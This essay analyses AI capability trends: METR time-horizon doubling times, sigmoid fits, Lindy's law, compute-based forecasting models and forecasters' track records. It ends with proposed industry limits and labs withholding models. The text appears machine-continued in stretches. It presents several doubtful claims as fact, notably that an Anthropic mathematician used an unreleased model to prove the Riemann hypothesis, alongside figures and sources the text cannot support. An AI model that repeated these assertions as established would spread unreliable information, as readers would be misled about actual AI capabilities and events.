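The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. It also averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

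In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend, but kept the original estimates for the oldest models.

| Models included | Doubling time with original tasks | Doubling time with enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
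| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes. Its new task collection lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in its measurements, so the doubling times in the table are approximate.

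By then the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks. METR had timed people successfully completing only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take them eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

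METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 110 days. Most of the human completion times in the new task collection are estimates.

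Errors in those times affect the trend's level more than its slope. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would double, and the line would move up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. However, METR's strongest experts may have attempted the hardest tasks, in which case the error would grow with task length and change the slope. The data to test this weren't available.

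Release dates predict horizons only because compute, data and research staff have grown over time, so it is still odd that the fit is so close. Moore's law also depended on growing inputs, but chip research expanded over decades and the industry had a well-known target. AI investment has probably been less steady, which makes a straight line more surprising. Yet *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) notes that developers had greatly expanded one kind of training and completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, without any very large jump in performance. Frequent releases may be part of the reason, since they divide a big improvement into several small ones.

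### When the line got steeper

If people steer a trend at a fixed rate, the rate should hold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up by comparing forecasts on four measures: METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's index of general capability, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning programming test. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date.

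A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so the analysts fitted each curve to the early data only and measured its errors over the next six months. They then added one data point and repeated the process until they had used all the data. This method is called *expanding-window validation*.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for *reasoning models* and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, appeared in 2024, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test can't determine the exact shape of the speed-up. Epoch AI also chose the candidate curves after the speed-up had become visible, which made the test easier than forecasting at the time.

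WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

The rise in three measures is evidence against a thermostat set to a fixed rate. In Alexander's example, the laser had no visible effect on the transistor graph, but here the line bent at about the time a new kind of model arrived. The thousand-coin-flips model is consistent with this only if the new training methods changed many of the coins at once.

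A race between companies fits better. Like chipmakers in the late 1990s, AI laboratories could push each other to go faster without slowing down when they got ahead. But a race doesn't explain why the rate would be steady before and after the bend.

Training compute doesn't explain the bend either, if it grew fivefold a year throughout. When the horizon doubled every seven months, compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 per doubling, but now that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the factor is only about 1.6. Developers are therefore getting more measured capability from each increase in training compute. They may have found better methods, let models compute for longer on each problem, or trained them on tasks more like METR's.

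### Better models, or training closer to the test

Becker favours the last of these. Many people attribute the change around 2024 to *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. It works best when a computer can easily check the answer, and METR also needs tasks that are easy to check. Becker therefore suspects that the training tasks have come to resemble the measured ones. If so, the measured progress would be real, but progress on a more representative set of tasks would be slower.

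He suggests two other possible causes of the bend. Some of METR's harder tasks may favour AI because the agent can check its score as often as it likes. The bend could also be luck, since the trend rested on only about 20 effective data points, though this has become less plausible now that the horizon has kept doubling in under four months.

The unit of measurement could create a false bend as well. METR's method assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and finds that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the leading models crossed the easy range in 2024, the line would have looked steeper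 for a while.

The dates don't support this as the main explanation. In METR's January estimates, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The horizon doubled about every 174 days while models were mostly crossing the easy range, and about every 113 days beyond it. The estimates are very uncertain, but progress didn't slow where Fithian's result implies it became harder.

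Evidence from ordinary work gives some support to Becker's main explanation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at tasks from inside OpenAI and Google. As Faisal reports, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. But Naam inferred METR horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index instead of using direct measurements. Employees may also give harder work to better models, which would make the internal trend look flatter than it is.

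Poor results on tasks that require judgement are harder to interpret. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of employees. Both results show the models' level of ability but not how fast it is rising. Becker starts from the assumption that levels differ widely between kinds of work while rates of improvement are similar. Only repeated tests on the same judgement tasks could show whether he is right.

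To reconcile the two views, he suggests that initial training on large amounts of text improves models at almost everything, perhaps doubling general capability every six months. Reinforcement learning then adds faster progress in fields that companies choose, starting with those where it is cheapest. If he is right, companies steer some capability trends by choosing what to train on, which would affect programming benchmarks more than overall ability.

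### Do laboratories make up for shortages?

If AI laboratories behaved like Alexander's chipmakers, they would buy more chips when training runs couldn't get any longer. Very long runs aren't worthwhile because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around 2027. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year after that, more and faster chips would have to supply the whole increase, instead of a factor of 3.6.

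Developers could build large clusters of chips faster or spread a training run across several clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google and OpenAI had already used several clusters to train Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. This shows that they can get around the limits of a single cluster, but a company would also use several clusters if it simply wanted as much compute as possible, or if it took a larger share of the world's chips as supply growth slowed after 2023.

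As with clean air, easing off would be better evidence of steering, because a laboratory that only wanted more compute would have no reason to cut back on chips after an unusually large increase. Checking for this would require comparing each input's growth year by year, since a single average rate since 2020 can't show it. Companies could also compensate only so much, because annual capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up total chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

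Research at Anthropic suggests the opposite kind of feedback, in which a lead produces a bigger lead. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside the company to study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before.

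These estimates are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 times or 3 times, and including other developers' models lowered its main benchmark estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

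If AI speeds up its own development, λ in the earlier equation for surprises becomes negative. With λ = −0.2, a 10% lead over the expected path grows to 12% after a year and 14.4% after two, whereas steering would shrink it. The line would then curve upward, and it would have been straight before partly because AI had contributed so little to AI research.

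## How far can an AI trend line be extended?

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) described a trend that ended almost immediately. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

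*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) adds later experiments to OpenAI's graph. Compute for the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend of one doubling every 3.4 months implied about ten doublings. Epoch AI has measured slower growth too, at fivefold a year since 2020, or one doubling every five months, though it covers only language models and OpenAI included AI systems of every kind. The 3.4-month trend was itself a break from an earlier one. Before 2012, compute for breakthrough models grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, according to *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

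Within two months of OpenAI's announcement, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the fast period had to be short because of its cost. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending on the largest run has to grow about eightfold a year, so a $10 million run in 2018 would lead to a $5.5 billion run in 2021. Developers could increase spending that fast only while they were moving from small budgets to large ones. By the same calculation, today's fivefold growth in compute a year requires spending on the largest run, including the cost of running it for longer, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Even this slower growth can't last long. If all capital spending on AI grew that fast from $1 trillion, it would reach about $46 trillion in three years, more than a third of the world's output.

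The steep part of METR's time-horizon line may have a similar limit. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, because developers can expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets only while that share is small. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when the time horizon was doubling every 110 days, which is still about tenfold a year.

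### Has the curve already turned?

A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then flattens:

horizon = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the turning point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and begins to level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted this curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. The fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. They later presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML as a position paper titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

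In his May 2026 post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave such a fit first place in a mock hall of fame for premature sigmoids. He wrote that "a team from Wharton" had fitted a curve to METR's data in early 2026 and that the next AI model released landed far above it. He doesn't name the paper or the AI model, but the description fits Ge and colleagues, two of whom work at the Wharton School.

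Their own numbers support him. GPT-5 appeared two months after the supposed turning point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve typically misses the data by about five minutes, so its ceiling can't be much above five hours. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison is slightly unfair, because METR had enlarged its task collection, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The equivalent ceiling would be near eight hours, and the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours. But by November the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, far longer than either ceiling.

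The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimized errors in minutes, whereas METR works with logarithms. In minutes, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the squared error, while a 100% error on a one-minute horizon adds 1. A few recent models therefore determined the shape of the whole curve. The data also left out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its chart in December.

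METR has a more general objection to fitting sigmoids. The left side of the curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. If *E* is the horizon that pure exponential growth would give, the sigmoid can be rewritten as

horizon = *E* / (1 + *E*/*L*)

When *E* is 10 hours, a ceiling of 100 hours gives a horizon of 9.1 hours and a ceiling of a million hours gives 10.0. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was far less precise than that, so measurements like these can't be used to distinguish the two ceilings. A trend line that has been straight so far is therefore very weak evidence against a ceiling not far above the current level.

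Ge and colleagues' second model treats capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The first reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, but the horizons had not flattened by November. Growth could continue if another breakthrough as big as reasoning added a third sigmoid. Alexander describes airspeed records similarly. Propellers gave way to turbojets and eventually to ramjets, which reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

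But if continued growth always counts as a new breakthrough, the model can forecast very little without an estimate of how often breakthroughs come. Ge and colleagues leave that estimate to others. They also call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show how fragile existing forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own.

### Lindy's law

Alexander agrees that every exponential must flatten eventually, but he objects to the habit of assuming that it will flatten now. His examples are UN projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off and energy forecasts that showed the same for solar power. He thinks the best remedy is to understand the process. An epidemiologist who knows how fast an infection spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are still susceptible can forecast when an epidemic will slow down. When nobody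 understands the process, he falls back on *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that it will last about as long again as it already has.

The rule follows from assuming that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted *a* years will survive another *s* years only if that fraction is below *a*/(*a* + *s*), so

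chance of ending within *s* years = *s* / (*a* + *s*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

He says that the trend should last another seven years "on average" and that the rule gives a median, but only the median is right. The formula gives a 50% chance that the trend ends within seven years, but the mean is infinite because extremely long survival is too likely. The formula is one of a family called Pareto distributions. If we instead use the member of that family whose *mean* remaining life is seven years, the chance of the trend ending within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%, and the median is just under three years.

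The starting date matters just as much. Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's line got steeper around 2024. The new slope was about two years old when he wrote, so by his rule it had a 50% chance of changing within the next two years. Lindy's law doesn't distinguish between a slowdown and a speed-up, so the change could be a further acceleration.

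Many things don't follow Lindy's law. A radioactive atom's chance of surviving another year is the same however old it is, and an 80-year-old can't expect to live to 160. A trend that uses up a limited resource is more like the 80-year-old. OpenAI's compute trend was about six years old in 2018, so Lindy's law gave it a two-thirds chance of lasting three more years, but a cost calculation would have shown that it was nearly over. Alexander recommends the law only for "conditions of true ignorance", and AI forecasters have some information about data centres and budgets.

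### Extending the line or modelling the inputs

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used that knowledge to build a model. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, *E*, and new ideas may get harder to find:

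d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, and a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. Then

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

In the model, halving compute growth also halves the growth of the horizon. Compute is the model's only limit on algorithmic research, which rules out a *software-only singularity*, where AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. When human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

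Models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were compared to check that γ is constant. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons that remained after adjusting for differences between families and benchmarks. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

They then use OpenAI's own projections, in which compute keeps to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. The delay is longer at higher reliability because more of the progress has to happen in the slow period. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, for example, a milestone two doublings away comes 14 months late, and one eight doublings away comes almost five years late.

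Both dates already look too late. A month of work is about two doublings beyond a working week, so at 110 days per doubling the one-month horizon would arrive around mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Becker now leans towards thinking AI will reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown in compute matters. That is little evidence of whether the model is right about slowdowns, since compute has not slowed yet.

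Most of the error came from the slope. METR warned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that long-range forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the current level. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. Those doublings would take 4.8 years at 218 days each, but only 2.4 years at 110. Errors in level matter much less. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which moves the date by two months at most. METR also expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and automated AI research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. The speed-up that METR later estimated at Anthropic suggests that the effect of automation came before the slowdown.

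The history of chips gives another reason to doubt models based on inputs. Someone who had forecast chip density in 1990 from the industry's revenue and investment would probably have done worse than someone who had just extended the trend line. In a rough comparison that stops at 2010, density tracks time slightly more closely than it tracks cumulative investment, and it tracks annual revenue and annual investment less closely than either. Some things made progress harder over time and others made it easier, and they seem to have roughly cancelled out. However, stopping at 2010 favours the trend line because it leaves out most of the years in which the industry struggled to keep up.

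Steering would produce the same result. If companies spend more when the problems get harder, spending varies while progress keeps the same pace, just as Rowe's driver moves the pedal to hold a constant speed. The date then predicts progress better than spending does, even though spending causes the progress. This works only until the companies can't increase spending any further. A forecaster who tracks costs may see that point years ahead, but extending the trend line gives no warning of it.

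### Choosing the line afterwards

Whether a trend looks straight also depends on what someone chooses to plot. When Alexander wrote about a debate over whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps, one commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that people can always find some measure, group or period that gives a straight line. For instance, to make the rise of AlphaGo look gradual, one would have to plot the skill ratings of Go programs inside a single company over four years, out of 54 years of research on computer Go. A reader of Becker's essay quotes Moore making a similar joke about his own law, that its name had come to cover almost anything about semiconductors that looked straight on semi-log paper.

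This objection also applies to time horizons, since Fithian showed that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. The problem could get worse for long tasks. Cotra explains on her blog Planned Obsolescence that a team can easily divide up a month-long software project but can't usefully split an hour of debugging. A model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much bigger projects by breaking them into pieces, and its horizon would rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. One of her colleagues proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which could produce a different curve from the same results.

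Forecasts made in advance are a fairer test, because the forecaster has to choose the measure before seeing the results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from 2025 were higher than most:

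| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |

Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. These results favour straight lines, but they come from one period in which the faster trend continued. If it had stopped, most of the same forecasts would have been too high together. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large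 effect on GDP or employment by now, which a capability graph doesn't show.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to choose the slope without hindsight. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median forecast at 24 hours and her 80th percentile at 40, in case the recent pace was faster. Within weeks, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 convinced her that her forecast was much too low, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

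The working-week horizon that METR reported in November falls between her two forecasts, so she may have overreacted to one very noisy measurement. Extending the line from five hours at the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023 gives about 42 hours by the end of the year. This is very close to the November figure, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Extrapolating from the data since 2023 worked well, but in January there was no sure way to know that those were the right years to use.

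### If people hold the line up

If people keep a trend going by choice, they can also choose to change it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development in November 2026. He suggested *perplexity*, a form of prediction error, as the shared measure. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of a text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers can estimate perplexity from a scaling law before a training run, so they could plan around an agreed limit much as chipmakers planned around the roadmap, although chipmakers treated their targets as a minimum.

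Alexander's clean-air argument suggests how such a limit might fail. Companies that still wanted more capable models would put more effort into methods the limit didn't cover, such as reinforcement learning or letting models think for longer. Perplexity would stay within the limit while time horizons kept rising. An agreement to slow capability would have to cover those methods too.

An intervention can also matter without changing the trend line. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). METR's trend follows the best public model from any company, so the delay would not show up on the graph if a competitor released a similar model on time. The delay could still make Anthropic's model more secure. We can judge it by its effect on security and by what Anthropic gave up by waiting, just as the effect of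 a clean-air law may appear in the price of cars.

Withholding models would make the graph even harder to interpret. More than two dozen sources told Mills that people at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, or even stop training new ones. Both companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. METR publishes horizons only for public models. If horizons double every 110 days, models kept internal for six months would have horizons about three times as long as those on the public graph.

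If companies stopped releasing their best models, the trend line for public models would flatten, and a sigmoid fitted to it would show a turning point caused only by release policy. The line for internal models could keep rising, or even steepen if companies used the withheld models for research. If companies stopped training instead, both lines would flatten. Outsiders would need the companies' internal records to tell these cases apart.
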